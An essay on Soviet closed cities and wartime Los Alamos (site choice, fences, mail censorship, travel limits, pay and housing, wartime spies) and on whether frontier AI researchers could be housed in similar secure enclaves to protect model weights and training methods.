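# Closed Cities and Isolated Weapons Laboratories, and Whether Frontier AI Researchers Could Be Housed the Same Way

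## Why governments put weapons researchers behind fences

A closed city is a town that people may enter or live in only with official permission. The Soviet Union built the best-known ones, starting in the late 1940s, for the scientists and workers who made its nuclear weapons. Russia still has dozens under the legal name ZATO, an abbreviation for "closed administrative-territorial formation". The historian Siddiqi (2021), in *Atomized urbanism*, counted 38 in 2019, down from 45 ten years earlier, though the drop reflects new administrative definitions rather than physical changes to the towns.

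The United States had fenced towns before the Soviet Union did. During the Second World War the Manhattan Project, its program to build an atomic bomb, built guarded communities at Los Alamos in New Mexico, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. China later ran its weapons work from a base in the highland province of Qinghai. The wider term "enclave" covers any town, base, compound or other site where researchers both live and work under security control. Since 2023 some writers on AI policy have proposed secure compounds for the people who build the most capable AI systems, often citing Los Alamos as the precedent.

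### The two tasks of a bomb program

Every nuclear weapons program has to make fissile material and design the weapon itself. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium whose atoms split in a chain reaction, releasing the energy of the explosion. The weapon has to bring enough of this material together, fast enough, to cause a nuclear explosion before the material blows itself apart.

Making the material for nuclear weapons is an industrial job. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that works in a bomb. It is chemically almost identical to the rest, so engineers have to separate the atoms by a tiny difference in mass, repeating the process many times in very large plants. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so operators make it from uranium in reactors, then dissolve the used fuel to extract it. The need for electricity, cooling water and empty land determined where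 the American plants went. According to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Site Selection*, General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, chose Oak Ridge partly for the hydroelectric dams nearby. He would not put the plutonium reactors there because an accident could have reached the city of Knoxville, so he bought 780 square miles for them along the Columbia River at Hanford. Planners had meant Oak Ridge for 13,000 people, but it held more than 75,000 by the end of the war.

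Designing the weapon takes physicists, chemists, metallurgists and explosives experts, and somewhere to set off test charges. Groves sent an officer to find a site west of the Mississippi and at least two hundred miles from any border, with outdoor space for testing and room for 265 residents. The site had to be safe from enemy bombers and curious citizens, according to *Site Selection*, a short account of the laboratory's origins. It did not need a dam. Los Alamos outgrew the plan almost at once. An unsigned 1954 report, published by Meade (2017) in *Notes on Los Alamos*, gives a population of 1,500 in January 1943 and more than 8,000 by late 1945, including soldiers and families.

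Even so, Los Alamos remained much smaller than the production plants. About 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went to producing fissile material and 4 percent to Los Alamos (Wellerstein 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*). The project had 125,310 employees at its peak in 1944, of whom at most a couple of thousand worked at Los Alamos (Wellerstein 2013, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*).

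Production plants and weapon design pose different secrecy problems. Plant work divides into small repetitive tasks, so managers can compartmentalize it, giving each worker only the information their own task requires. Thousands of people at Oak Ridge could watch dials without knowing what the plant was for. Weapon design is harder to compartmentalize, because a change in the explosive alters the demands on the metal, and a change in the metal alters the physics. Designers have to know a good deal about each other's work, so governments have tended to gather them in one place and put the barrier around the whole group. Because a design group is small, it can also do without a town of its own. Israel, South Africa and Pakistan built bombs with small secret teams near ordinary towns.

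Soviet planners worked under the same constraints. They built nuclear and heavy industrial towns beside rivers or lakes, and put many military institutes and test sites in remote districts where forest hid them from spies (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, *The long-run effects of R&D place-based policies*, 2020).

### Four layers of isolation

"Fence" is shorthand for four layers of isolation that a government can apply separately: hiding the site, controlling entry, limiting what insiders may say, and limiting their freedom to leave.

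Soviet officials hid Arzamas-16, their first weapons design center, by keeping it off public maps and naming it after a town about 75 kilometers away. Gates and badges control entry, as does security clearance, the official approval to see secrets that follows a background investigation. The FBI often took several weeks to investigate Manhattan Project recruits, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). The project also restricted speech. Every worker, including construction crews, signed a pledge of silence, and censors read the mail going in and out of Los Alamos. Exit control limits travel, resignation or later employment by people who hold secrets. Residents of Soviet closed cities, for example, needed permission to go out as well as to come in.

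The layers protect against different losses. A gate keeps strangers out but does not stop a spy with a valid badge, and a pledge of silence is meant to prevent gossip more than treason. A rival who cannot get the drawings may still hire an engineer who has tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing the work with others and that documents do not fully convey. Only exit control directly addresses the loss of this knowledge.

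A site can have some layers without others. Wartime Hanford had a secret purpose, barbed wire and military police. Robert Bubenzer, a supervisor there, remembered it as "almost like being in prison" in a 1986 interview that a reader quoted beneath Wellerstein's article. But workers could quit, and many did. Wellerstein reports that turnover among Hanford's construction workers averaged 20 percent a month, with three resignations for every dismissal. At Oak Ridge the rate was 17 percent for construction workers and 6.6 percent for the people who ran the plants. He estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, so most of those who had seen something of the project were no longer on the payroll when the war ended. The secret depended heavily on how little each of them knew.

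In 1953 the purpose of Los Alamos was public knowledge, and the town had two cinemas, a golf course, fourteen churches and a radio station affiliated with a national network. Guards still manned the gates, and everyone over the age of 13 needed a pass to get in, but residents could sign in dinner guests and an ordinary police force dealt with traffic. By then the strictest security covered only the laboratory's technical area, where staff needed a special clearance and even then could see only the data their own duties required.

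### What people got in return

Except in prison camps, states in country after country have had to offer skilled people pay, housing, supplies, status or a sense of mission in exchange for accepting the restrictions of life behind a fence.

The incentives a program can use depend on whom it is recruiting. "Wages were better than average," the Hanford reactor operator Jerry Saucier recalled in an interview that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces, adding that this was the only incentive to stay. Kattie Strickland, a Black janitor at Oak Ridge, thought she was rich because of her pay and cheap bed, although the project's segregation rules forbade her to live with her husband. The project's mission could do little to motivate either of them, because security rules kept the nature of the work from almost everyone outside the scientific staff. Scientists could be told what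 the project was about, and its significance and challenge drew them in, according to the laboratory history *Los Alamos*. Even so, recruiters had an extremely hard time, since most of the people they wanted were already doing important work.

A sense of mission is also easier to sustain in a war. To keep staff at Los Alamos in peacetime, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over in 1947, turned to houses and shops. According to the 1954 report that Meade edited, it planned to invest $127.6 million in technical facilities there and $121.7 million in the community. In its closed cities, the Soviet state offered better apartments, more goods in the shops and more cultural life than people could find elsewhere, a considerable privilege in a country where such things were scarce.

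### Talk inside, silence outside

The scientific argument for a fence is that researchers can safely share everything with each other if outsiders cannot get in and insiders cannot gossip. Groves let no one travel between Manhattan Project sites without his permission and preferred compartmentalization, which scientists rebelled against. At Los Alamos, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly colloquia where staff with the highest clearance heard about the project's main problems. Groves tolerated this because the discussions stayed inside the fence. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls this openness an exception, since everyone else was expected to keep to their own tasks.

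The fence that protects secrets also keeps out new ideas and, perhaps worse, critics. Researchers inside cannot publish, so outsiders cannot catch their mistakes or tell a minister that the whole approach is wrong. The economic historian Mark Harrison calls this a security-usability trade-off. Schweiger and colleagues apply the idea to the Soviet leadership, whose officials risked leaks if they shared a secret with competent advisers and bad decisions if they didn't. But a single spy can do more damage in an open laboratory, because one spy at a colloquium can learn what it would take a dozen to collect in a compartmentalized plant.

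Whether secrecy is worth the isolation depends mostly on how much of the relevant expertise is inside the fence. Wartime Los Alamos had Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe and John von Neumann at least some of the time, so it lost less by being cut off than a laboratory with less accomplished scientists would have. A laboratory loses more when good researchers in its field are working elsewhere and publishing.

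### How far to trust the evidence

Much of what people know about life in these places comes from memoirs, mostly by people who stayed and whose project succeeded. Construction workers who left Hanford after a month generally didn't write them. Personnel records correct for this only a little. Of those who resigned from Hanford construction, 26 percent gave illness as the reason, 13 percent working conditions and 7 percent living conditions, but some may have given their employer a polite reason rather than the real one.

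Censorship also shaped the written record. The Smyth Report, the American government's official account, released in August 1945, emphasizes physics because physicists everywhere already knew much of it. Wellerstein points out that the report left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how, which were harder to come by. The gaps in the Soviet record were far wider. Archival research on Soviet secrecy became possible only in the 1990s, as Siddiqi recounts in *The materiality of secrets*, and the Russian Academy of Sciences published its ten volumes of documents on the atomic project between 1998 and 2009. David Holloway wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, still a standard history, without archival documents, and in Siddiqi's judgment he missed some important details as a result. Schweiger and colleagues could find no comprehensive account of how sites were chosen for the Soviet research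 towns.

A harder problem is that none of these cases has a control group, and archival research can't supply one. Los Alamos succeeded behind a fence, but the same people with the same money might have succeeded without one, perhaps sooner, or might have quickly lost the secret. Germany's failure to build a bomb can't serve as the comparison, because its program never came close to industrial production, and on Wellerstein's account that alone is enough to explain the failure.

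The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a study by Schweiger and colleagues of what they call Science Cities, 95 middle-sized towns that the Soviet state filled with research facilities. They matched Science Cities with ordinary towns that had been similar after the war in size, location, nearby industry and population growth. Two decades after the Soviet Union fell, the Science Cities had better-educated residents, more research jobs and more patents. This is decent evidence that a concentration of scientists has a lasting effect on a town, but weak evidence about the effect of fences, because only some of the 95 were closed, and those also received money, equipment and hand-picked staff. The study also did not measure how well anyone designed weapons.

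### Frontier AI and what there is to steal

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. The term now appears in law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, places safety and reporting duties on "large frontier developers", according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation.

Frontier AI companies have two main kinds of secret. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. The files can run to terabytes, but a person with unrestricted access could easily copy them, according to *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a May 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make AI training cheaper or better, and they are often simple enough to explain aloud. In *Security*, a talk published by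 the research group FAR.AI, the speaker considers them much harder to protect than weights because a valuable one may amount to a couple of lines of code.

Stolen model weights are easier to use than a stolen bomb design. A spy who stole a bomb design still had to find a state that could build plants like Oak Ridge or Hanford, but a thief who copies model weights skips the expensive training and needs only enough computers to run the model. Algorithmic secrets are more like the knowledge of the designers at Los Alamos. Researchers carry them in their heads, so securing a data center is not enough to protect them.

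People who propose enclaves for AI expect the technology to decide military competition between states and believe that its builders cannot keep it from foreign spies. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) think China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. They propose new data centers in remote places with vetted staff. An enclave would put the researchers themselves under the same protection.

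## Life and rules at Los Alamos, 1943–1945

At Los Alamos the American army applied all four layers of isolation at once to scientists who came as civilians and could have refused. Truslow's *Manhattan District History* (1973) is the most detailed official account of how they lived. Truslow, a Women's Army Corps lieutenant at the laboratory, drew on the memories of people still there in 1946. Written records were patchy because officers had settled many matters aloud for secrecy and had destroyed some papers.

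### Choosing the mesa

In the autumn of 1942 army engineers in Albuquerque surveyed five places in New Mexico without knowing what the site was for. The two finalists were Jemez Springs, where the army would have had to build 70 percent of the housing it needed immediately, and the Los Alamos Ranch School, a boys' boarding school with 54 buildings. The school stood on a mesa 16 miles from the nearest town, its entrance was easy to guard, and the government already owned most of the land around it. Groves chose the school that November. The Secretary of War told the Secretary of Agriculture, who controlled the forest land, that he wanted the land for "a demolition range". The army bought the school for $350,000 and took much of the private land through the courts. Some owners, including Elfego Gomez of Española, objected to the price.

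*Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), a record of the laboratory's technical and administrative work, gives two security reasons for choosing a site as remote as Los Alamos. Outsiders would find it hard to reach, and the staff would have few chances to let something slip to friends or colleagues elsewhere. The scientists strengthened the second reason by insisting on free discussion inside the laboratory, which led the army to make the restrictions around it harsher than usual.

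According to an anniversary article, *New Laboratory Forged "The Army Way"*, Groves thought Los Alamos ideal for security, and Oppenheimer thought it an idyllic retreat for scientists.

### The rules

The army kept even the name Los Alamos secret, so officials wrote "Site Y" or "Project Y" and residents said "the Hill". Most mail went to P.O. Box 1663 in Santa Fe. Piccolo (2022), in *Guarding Science*, notes that the box number also replaced the town's name on driver's licenses and on birth and death certificates. The security office arranged cover names for the best-known scientists, who used them on car registrations, insurance policies and ration books. Enrico Fermi traveled as Henry Farmer, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr as Nicholas Baker. New Mexico agreed to accept tax returns under numbers instead of names. It expected Los Alamos residents to pay its income tax, although they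 could not vote there in the 1944 presidential election because they lived on a federal reservation.

A wire fence nearly ten feet high, topped with barbed wire, enclosed the town, and a similar one inside it enclosed the laboratory's Technical Area. Military police checked passes at the gates, and the color of a badge showed how much of the laboratory its wearer could enter. Friends and relatives could not visit until the war ended. Engineers fitted the inner fence with a vibration alarm, but wind set it off so often that the guards gave up on it in January 1945. The physicist Richard Feynman found a hole in the outer fence and amused himself by going out through the gate and coming back through the hole, until the sergeant noticed that he never came in through the gate.

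Security rules limited what residents could say in private life as well as at work. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Mail Censorship* (2018), residents could write that they were in New Mexico but not exactly where. They also could not mention their colleagues' names or professions, or how many people lived at Los Alamos. From December 1943 they posted their letters unsealed. A censor read each one, then either sealed it and sent it on or returned it to the writer. Censors also read incoming letters. Security officers listened in on some long-distance calls and reviewed all telegrams, and the army allowed no private telephones in homes.

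People minded the rules on leaving most. Employees could not travel beyond a limited local area, or have any contact with acquaintances outside the project, except on laboratory business or in a "personal emergency", which nobody defined to general satisfaction. Their families could not live in Santa Fe or any other town within 40 miles. Employees could not have bank accounts nearby either, so the army's grocery store kept about $30,000 in cash for paychecks. Groves (1943), in *Oppenheimer's Travel Guidance*, also asked Oppenheimer not to fly, not to drive more than a few miles and to take a guard when he drove around town. The laboratory lifted the general ban on travel and outside contact in the autumn of 1944. Hawkins and colleagues describe general relief, although a small group had thought the restrictions too lax.

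### Who asked for censorship

Groves maintained that the scientists themselves prompted the censorship of their mail. In a memoir passage reproduced in McClenahan's *Mail Censorship … A (Mostly) Serious Business In Los Alamos*, he wrote that there was no censorship at first and that rumors of opened letters turned out to be false, but that by then some of "the more thoughtful members of the laboratory" were urging him to introduce it. Hawkins and colleagues also report that many members wanted it. David Hawkins, who wrote that part of the history, was in a position to know but was hardly neutral, since he administered security for the laboratory's staff and their families. Truslow allows that someone may have opened a few letters by mistake, and describes censorship as a further safeguard that Oppenheimer approved once the issue had come up.

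Residents remembered censorship as something the army imposed on them. When the physicist Robert Carter received a letter from his mother with large sections cut out, he took it to Oppenheimer, who went to the security officer and told him never to do it again. Paul Numerof, a young soldier, understood why the army read outgoing letters, but nobody ever told him why it read incoming ones. Others accepted the practice. "Censorship was a natural thing," the physicist Darragh Nagle recalled. The residents' accounts and the official ones could both be true if some of the staff asked for censorship and several thousand people then had to live with it, but none of the official accounts names anyone who asked.

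### Uniforms, and a resignation

The original plan was stricter still. Groves and James Conant, the chemist who advised the government on the bomb project, set it out in February in the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943). The laboratory would begin on a civilian basis, under a contract with the University of California. When it moved on to large-scale experiments with dangerous material, no earlier than January 1944, its scientists and engineers would all be commissioned officers. Groves and Conant justified this by the danger of the work and the need for special security. Nobody hired as a civilian would have to accept a commission, but it is hard to see what place those who declined would have had.

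The army dropped its plan to put the laboratory under military control. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the difficulties the plan was meant to solve never appeared. The need to recruit scientists was probably at least as important a reason. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher opposed military control, and Bacher took his post on the understanding that he would resign the day it began.

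Edward Condon, a physicist from the Westinghouse company and one of only two administrative officers under Oppenheimer, resigned within about six weeks. The immediate cause, according to the Wikipedia article *Edward Condon*, was Groves's objection to a discussion Oppenheimer had held with Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Scientists could talk freely inside Los Alamos, but not with people at other sites. Condon wrote in his letter of resignation that he would be more useful at Westinghouse, because the security measures troubled him so much that he would become depressed and ineffective. He objected especially to talk of censoring mail and telephone calls, militarizing the staff and cutting them off from the outside world. People in charge were therefore discussing censorship in the spring of 1943, months before it began, which makes Groves's version of its origins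 look incomplete. Hawkins and colleagues add that Condon had never fully decided to stay, so the security measures may have settled a decision he was still making.

### Pay, rent and babies

Los Alamos set scientists' salaries either by a government scale, based on degrees and the years since earning them, or by a "no loss no gain" rule that matched their previous pay. Academics, whose university salaries normally covered ten months, received twelve-tenths of that salary for a full year. Recruits from industry earned more than recruits from universities, and technicians, whom the laboratory had to hire at market rates, often earned more than the younger scientists. The rules virtually froze salaries above $400 a month. The laboratory could not run a system of raises until officials approved one in February 1944.

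Housing was cheap, and rent depended on income, not the size of the home. A household earning $840 a year or less paid $5 a month, a scientist on $400 a month paid $50, and nobody paid more than $67. Utilities cost roughly $6 to $14 a month. In the spring of 1944, officials calculated that the real cost was three to five times what they were charging. They left the charges alone, partly because an increase would have caused unrest and partly because low bills helped with recruiting. The army also sold meals at about the cost of the food. Medical care was free, apart from a dollar a day for meals in the hospital. This served security as well as welfare, since residents didn't need to travel to see outside doctors.

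The planners had expected no more than 300 people and sized the housing and utilities accordingly. By the end of 1944 the population was 5,675. Each new family required more cooks, janitors and furnace men, who needed housing too. Scientists had first claim on housing. Other key workers could live on the site but had to move out if scientists needed the space, and many of the rest commuted from as far as 50 miles away. Truslow blames the lack of housing for heavy turnover among service staff.

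The residents were young, and they had children. In June 1944 Colonel Stafford Warren, the Manhattan Project's chief medical officer, reported that about a fifth of the married women were pregnant and that a sixth of the population were children, a third of them under two. The hospital had 24 beds in space designed for 19, and it had five maternity patients but only three beds allotted for them. Warren also warned that the town's many "intellectuals," strained by high-pressure work, would need and seek more medical care than the average person.

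Water was short for most of the war, and the worst failure came just after it. In the winter of 1945–46 the supply lines froze, and trucks hauled about 300,000 gallons a day up from the Rio Grande. Edward Wilder, a naval officer whose recollections appear in Truslow's history, remembered an estimate that flushing a toilet cost 25 cents. Officials encouraged everyone who could leave to go, and Wilder called it the low point of morale on the Hill.

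### Who was content and who was not

The scientists and their families arrived with what Hawkins called "enthusiasm and idealism". In the first weeks the apartments were unfinished, so several families at a time crowded into guest ranches near Santa Fe without proper kitchens, and the car bringing lunch up the mountain often broke down. Residents had some influence over how the place was run through an elected town council, which pressed the commanding officer about laundries, playgrounds and rents, and sometimes got its way. Its members considered the project's success the test of every recommendation.

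The army wanted the wives to work. The first commander, Colonel Harman, hoped to keep the population down by employing them, and asked permission not to charge rent to a second earner in the same home. Jane Wilson, a physicist's wife, found some of the censorship funny. If she or a friend forgot to enclose a check, the censors returned the letter with a polite note about absent-mindedness. Junior officers could not have family housing, and the authorities told Wilder that his wife could live no closer than 100 miles away. She came anyway, and the couple lived in a nearby national monument until the war ended. They always left its canyon on Sundays so that security officers wouldn't notice them.

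The soldiers were the unhappiest group Truslow describes. The first enlisted men had volunteered for service overseas but were sent to guard a mesa full of young men out of uniform. None of the soldiers could know what the work was. A fence ran through the middle of the site, and after about six in the evening soldiers and construction workers needed an invitation to cross it into the civilian area, although civilians could cross the other way to see a film. This segregation did not last long, but Truslow thought the project never recovered from the resentment it caused. Soldiers called the scientific workers "longhairs" and "phonies". They also did menial jobs for the civilians, who could have their families with them.

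Other soldiers did technical work. The army had given up on commissioning the scientists, but it drafted much of the junior staff. The Special Engineer Detachment, which took in drafted employees and other technically trained soldiers, had 1,823 men by October 1945. In May of that year, 29 percent held college degrees. They often worked long and irregular hours in the laboratory and then had military duties in the barracks. Married men could not bring their wives even to Santa Fe, and until August 1944 they could not visit them on leave. At S Site, where workers cast and machined the explosives for the bomb, nearly all the staff were military. Wilder and his colleagues believed the authorities used soldiers there because they considered the work too dangerous for civilians.

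About 60 young Native American women, mostly from the nearby pueblos, rode free army buses to work each day as maids. Truslow explains that maids saved the scientists' time and allowed their wives to take jobs. She records that many of the men who stoked the apartment furnaces spoke no English and that tenants complained about the heating, but she quotes none of the maids or furnace men. The closest thing to testimony is a complaint that reached Senator Carl Hatch of New Mexico, who asked the Secretary of War whether the project discriminated in housing against employees of Spanish ancestry. The question went to Groves, who ran the project, and his investigation cleared it. He found that the army had moved janitors' and carpenters' families of both Anglo and Spanish ancestry to cheaper units to make room for professional staff, and that many more Anglo than Spanish employees were living off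 the site. We can't tell what that comparison proves without knowing how many people of each group worked there. The army did enlarge some of the new units for bigger families.

The news of Hiroshima raised the soldiers' morale more than any of the amenities had. Truslow writes that the men who had been most bitter about their assignment suddenly found they had been a vital part of the project.

### Leaving

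Civilians could resign, as Condon had. An intelligence officer lectured them on secrecy before they left. For many men, the draft was a stronger deterrent to leaving, although nobody had designed it as one. Most of the scientific and technical staff were of draft age, and their exemption from military service depended on the laboratory certifying that it needed them. A young physicist who quit might well have been drafted, and the army could have sent him back to Los Alamos as a private.

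Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was better placed than most to leave Los Alamos. He had come with the scientists Britain sent, so he had a job and a sponsoring government to return to. He had joined the work because he feared that Germany would build a bomb, and he asked to leave late in 1944, when he learned that the Germans had abandoned the attempt. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience.

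Rotblat described his departure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985. When he asked to leave, James Chadwick, the head of the British group, showed him a thick file in which American agents accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He had in fact been meeting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but in breach of the security rules. The file also included dated conversations that he could show were invented. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box containing his research notes and letters had disappeared from the train between Washington and New York, and he never got it back.

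## What isolation did for the work and the secrets at Los Alamos

Oppenheimer reached New Mexico in March 1943, and his laboratory tested a bomb in July 1945. The army both brought the researchers together at Los Alamos and cut them off from the outside. Most of the evidence of benefit concerns bringing them together, though people who hold up Los Alamos as a model usually give the isolation some of the credit.

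In 1942 universities across the country were doing the physics for the bomb under separate contracts. The physicist John Manley spent that summer traveling between them and carrying results back to Oppenheimer in Berkeley, according to *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin 2000), a study of authority at the laboratory. Compartmentalization, which restricted what scientists could tell each other, made working together even harder. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, complained that having to withhold information from old friends such as Edward Teller spoiled even their conversations about permitted subjects. By October the planners had decided they needed a single laboratory. According to Hawkins and colleagues, without one even the basic measurements were suffering, and the engineering would be impossible.

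A central laboratory on an ordinary campus might have solved that problem. But Groves accepted free discussion inside the laboratory only in exchange for harsh restrictions around it, so the fence probably did make the openness possible in that war and under his command. That reflects what the army would tolerate and doesn't show that isolation improved the physics.

### The colloquium

Hans Bethe, the head of theoretical physics, proposed a weekly colloquium for the whole staff in May 1943. The laboratory's governing board agreed, asked Teller to organize it and said that someone should supervise the meetings carefully. At the first one, Oppenheimer reviewed the entire program. Groves told Oppenheimer that he and the post's commander were "disturbed" by this. Oppenheimer defended the colloquium on grounds of "effectiveness, morale and security". The appeal to security fits his rules for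 documents, which already assumed that some people could keep secrets more easily if they knew more.

Groves and Oppenheimer compromised on the Los Alamos colloquium by admitting only "staff members", which meant people with a scientific degree or equivalent training. Oppenheimer vouched for the senior scientists, and three employees had to vouch for each of the others. The rule shut out most technicians and most of the soldiers in the Special Engineer Detachment. Groves also forbade speakers to discuss engineering work at Chicago and Oak Ridge, or production schedules. Teller protested that such limits went against the spirit of the colloquium. Speakers often left out the figures most useful to an enemy.

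It is hard to say how much the colloquium helped the work. Hawkins thought that, of the laboratory's channels of communication, it was the hardest to justify on technical grounds and the most dangerous for security. He valued it because it gave people a sense of common effort, and Groves later described it in almost the same words. People shared most technical information through group seminars, written reports and ordinary conversation. The theoretical physicist Victor Weisskopf went further, saying that nobody could be creative without knowing the whole project. But when he praised the Coordinating Council, a meeting of group leaders, he said that what counted was the feeling of knowing what was going on, even if it was an illusion.

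Isolation also did not guarantee that people inside the fence talked to each other. By November 1943 Oppenheimer was warning the board that the laboratory had grown so complicated that relations between its divisions were a problem. Two months later, a committee set up to handle communication with other sites had to turn to communication within Los Alamos.

### The summer of 1944

The best evidence that having everyone in one place helped the work comes from the laboratory's worst technical crisis. The staff were working on two bomb designs. The gun design shot one piece of fissile material into another. Implosion used explosives to squeeze the material together. Implosion was much harder, so most of the effort went into the gun.

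Plutonium made in a reactor contains a second form, plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons spontaneously. In the summer of 1944, physicists at Los Alamos measured the first reactor-made samples and found far too many of these neutrons for a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of plutonium into another. The chain reaction would start before the pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. On July 17 the project's leaders gave up on the plutonium gun. The gun would still work with uranium, but Hanford's plutonium would be useless unless the laboratory mastered implosion.

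Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory within weeks. The Department of Energy dates the change to July and Hawkins to August, presumably because it took time to carry out. Two new divisions took over implosion, one under the physicist Robert Bacher and the other under the chemist George Kistiakowsky, using groups from experimental physics and ordnance. Chemists and physicists left idle by the failure of the plutonium gun went straight into implosion work. Theorists joined particular experimental groups, went to their meetings and advised them. By the following July the two new divisions employed almost 35 percent of the laboratory's staff, and they tested an implosion bomb that month, a year after the decision.

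Oppenheimer could reorganize the laboratory quickly because the people he needed already worked for him and lived within a few miles of each other. He didn't have to negotiate with a dozen universities or wait for families to move. A laboratory in a city could have offered much of this too. When the reorganized laboratory needed more people, its isolation made hiring harder. Recruiters went to Chicago and Oak Ridge for scientists, but Los Alamos had too few houses for newcomers, and officials ended up offering machinists a bonus to come without their families.

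In November 1944 Oppenheimer also sought help from a rocket group at the California Institute of Technology that had experienced engineers and its own workshops. The group took on explosive components, fuses and test drops. By the next spring both sides admitted that they didn't understand each other's responsibilities and were not exchanging enough information, so they set up a liaison office at Los Alamos, a teletype link and regular flights. The distance was a nuisance but evidently manageable, even at the most urgent stage of the project.

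Open discussion had not led to a fair hearing for implosion, either. Seth Neddermeyer, the physicist who championed it, had worked in relative obscurity under William Parsons, a naval officer who gave the method low priority and did not get along with him. Late in 1943, a visitor, the Princeton mathematician John von Neumann, persuaded Oppenheimer that implosion was worth much more effort. If the laboratory had barred outside consultants, it would have started the crisis further behind.

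### The cost of separation from the other sites

Los Alamos was cut off from the rest of the Manhattan Project as well as from the public. Under a June 1943 agreement, only named representatives could exchange information with Chicago, and only about chemistry, metallurgy and some nuclear properties of the materials. They could discuss when small experimental samples would arrive, but not when there would be enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb. Only three people at Los Alamos received estimates of that date.

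The laboratory badly needed this information because its task was to have a weapon ready by the time the material was. The estimates that arrived in the first summer were vague and contradicted each other. The governing board said that it could not make a schedule and that this "blind operation" would certainly cause unnecessary delays. It asked for a full-time representative at Oak Ridge, and in November Groves's organization agreed to let Oppenheimer visit. The difficulty eased the next spring, mainly because material had begun to arrive and the staff could see for themselves. Hawkins remarked that the virtues of the isolation were apparently difficult to separate from its vices, which is fairly strong criticism from an administrator of the system writing in an official history.

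Secrecy also made routine business awkward. Much of what the laboratory needed to know about guns, explosives and detonators came from agencies that were not supposed to know it existed, so staff used blind addresses, a Denver telephone number and another organization's identity cards. Suppliers shipped many goods to an office in Los Angeles, which forwarded them. Officers of the University of California, which officially ran the laboratory, could not take part in policy discussions there.

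Hawkins doesn't estimate how many weeks of delay all this caused. Groves maintained that compartmentalization saved time because it made people "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. That may well have been true in a production plant, but it's a poor defense of withholding delivery dates from the people who had to plan around them.

### Other explanations for the success

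Money is an obvious alternative explanation. In the Harvard Gazette's *Closer look at father of atomic bomb* (2023), the historian Steven Shapin says that both the task and the resources were enormous. Academics used to small budgets and plenty of time now had large budgets and little time. The laboratory also depended on the far more expensive plants that made the material for its bombs. In *Groves and the Scientists*, Goldberg (1995) complains that histories of the project dwell on the virtuoso performance at Los Alamos, when the scientists' work was one of many critical components.

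The recruits also brought equipment and knowledge with them. Groups arrived with a cyclotron on loan from Harvard, two particle accelerators from Wisconsin and another from Illinois, which let work start much earlier than it otherwise could have. At the opening lectures in April 1943, the physicist Robert Serber estimated how much uranium or plutonium a bomb would need, and his estimates turned out to be about right. Hawkins attributed this partly to luck, but also to how advanced the theory already was. Scientists had developed that theory before they were isolated at Los Alamos.

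Colleagues had expected little of Oppenheimer as a manager, and one said he couldn't run a hamburger stand. Afterwards Bethe, Teller and Fermi all described him as an exceptional director, and Weisskopf recalled that he seemed to be present at every important step. Thorpe and Shapin argue that the scientists partly made him into such a leader because they needed someone to stand up to the army for them, and warn that the praise came mostly from physicists. Neddermeyer thought he was an intellectual snob. The physicist Isidor Rabi told Weisskopf that the "mood of exaltation" in their recollections "was not shared by everybody," and that people had forgotten the extreme tension at Los Alamos.

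Wartime purpose is the hardest of these causes to separate from isolation. Scientists who believed they were racing Germany would have worked hard almost anywhere. They put up with the fence for the same reason, so their good morale is weak evidence of how people with less at stake would behave. Still, it is fairly clear from the evidence that concentration, money and talent did more for the work than isolation did.

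### Four spies

At least four people at Los Alamos passed information to the Soviet Union during the war. All of them had permission to be there, and none needed to get a letter past the censors, since spies could hand material to couriers in person.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came with the scientists Britain sent. The British government had vouched for him, and Groves's officers relied on that, so he passed easily through entry control. He was a senior theorist who attended meetings across the laboratory. Carr (2020), a historian at Los Alamos, adds in *Oscar Seborer* that Fuchs had earlier worked on the theory behind the control system for a uranium enrichment plant, so he understood both how to make the material and how to use it. In June 1945 he met Harry Gold, an American courier, in Santa Fe and gave him papers. Stricter compartmentalization might have reduced what Fuchs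 knew about other people's work, but it couldn't have kept him from the physics of implosion, because that was his job.

Theodore Hall had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist at the laboratory. He was able to get around its isolation by going on leave to New York in October 1944, at about the time the laboratory relaxed its ban on travel. He found a Soviet contact there himself, and couriers later came to New Mexico for his reports. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, his information on implosion supplemented and confirmed what Fuchs supplied. Neither man knew the other was spying, so Soviet scientists had two independent accounts to compare.

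David Greenglass, an army machinist, worked on the explosives. The colloquium excluded non-staff, so he knew the shapes of some parts and how workers cast them, but little of the theory. The limits on his private life were easier to evade. His wife took an apartment in Albuquerque, where Gold collected sketches from him the day after seeing Fuchs.

Oscar Seborer, an army technician with some training in electrical engineering, was not publicly known as a spy until Klehr and Haynes (2019) identified him from FBI files in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. His family had many communist connections, but the background check evidently did not stop him. The navy began to treat him as a security risk only in 1949, and he left the country in 1951. An associate told an FBI informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". It is still unclear what he passed on from Los Alamos, or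 how.

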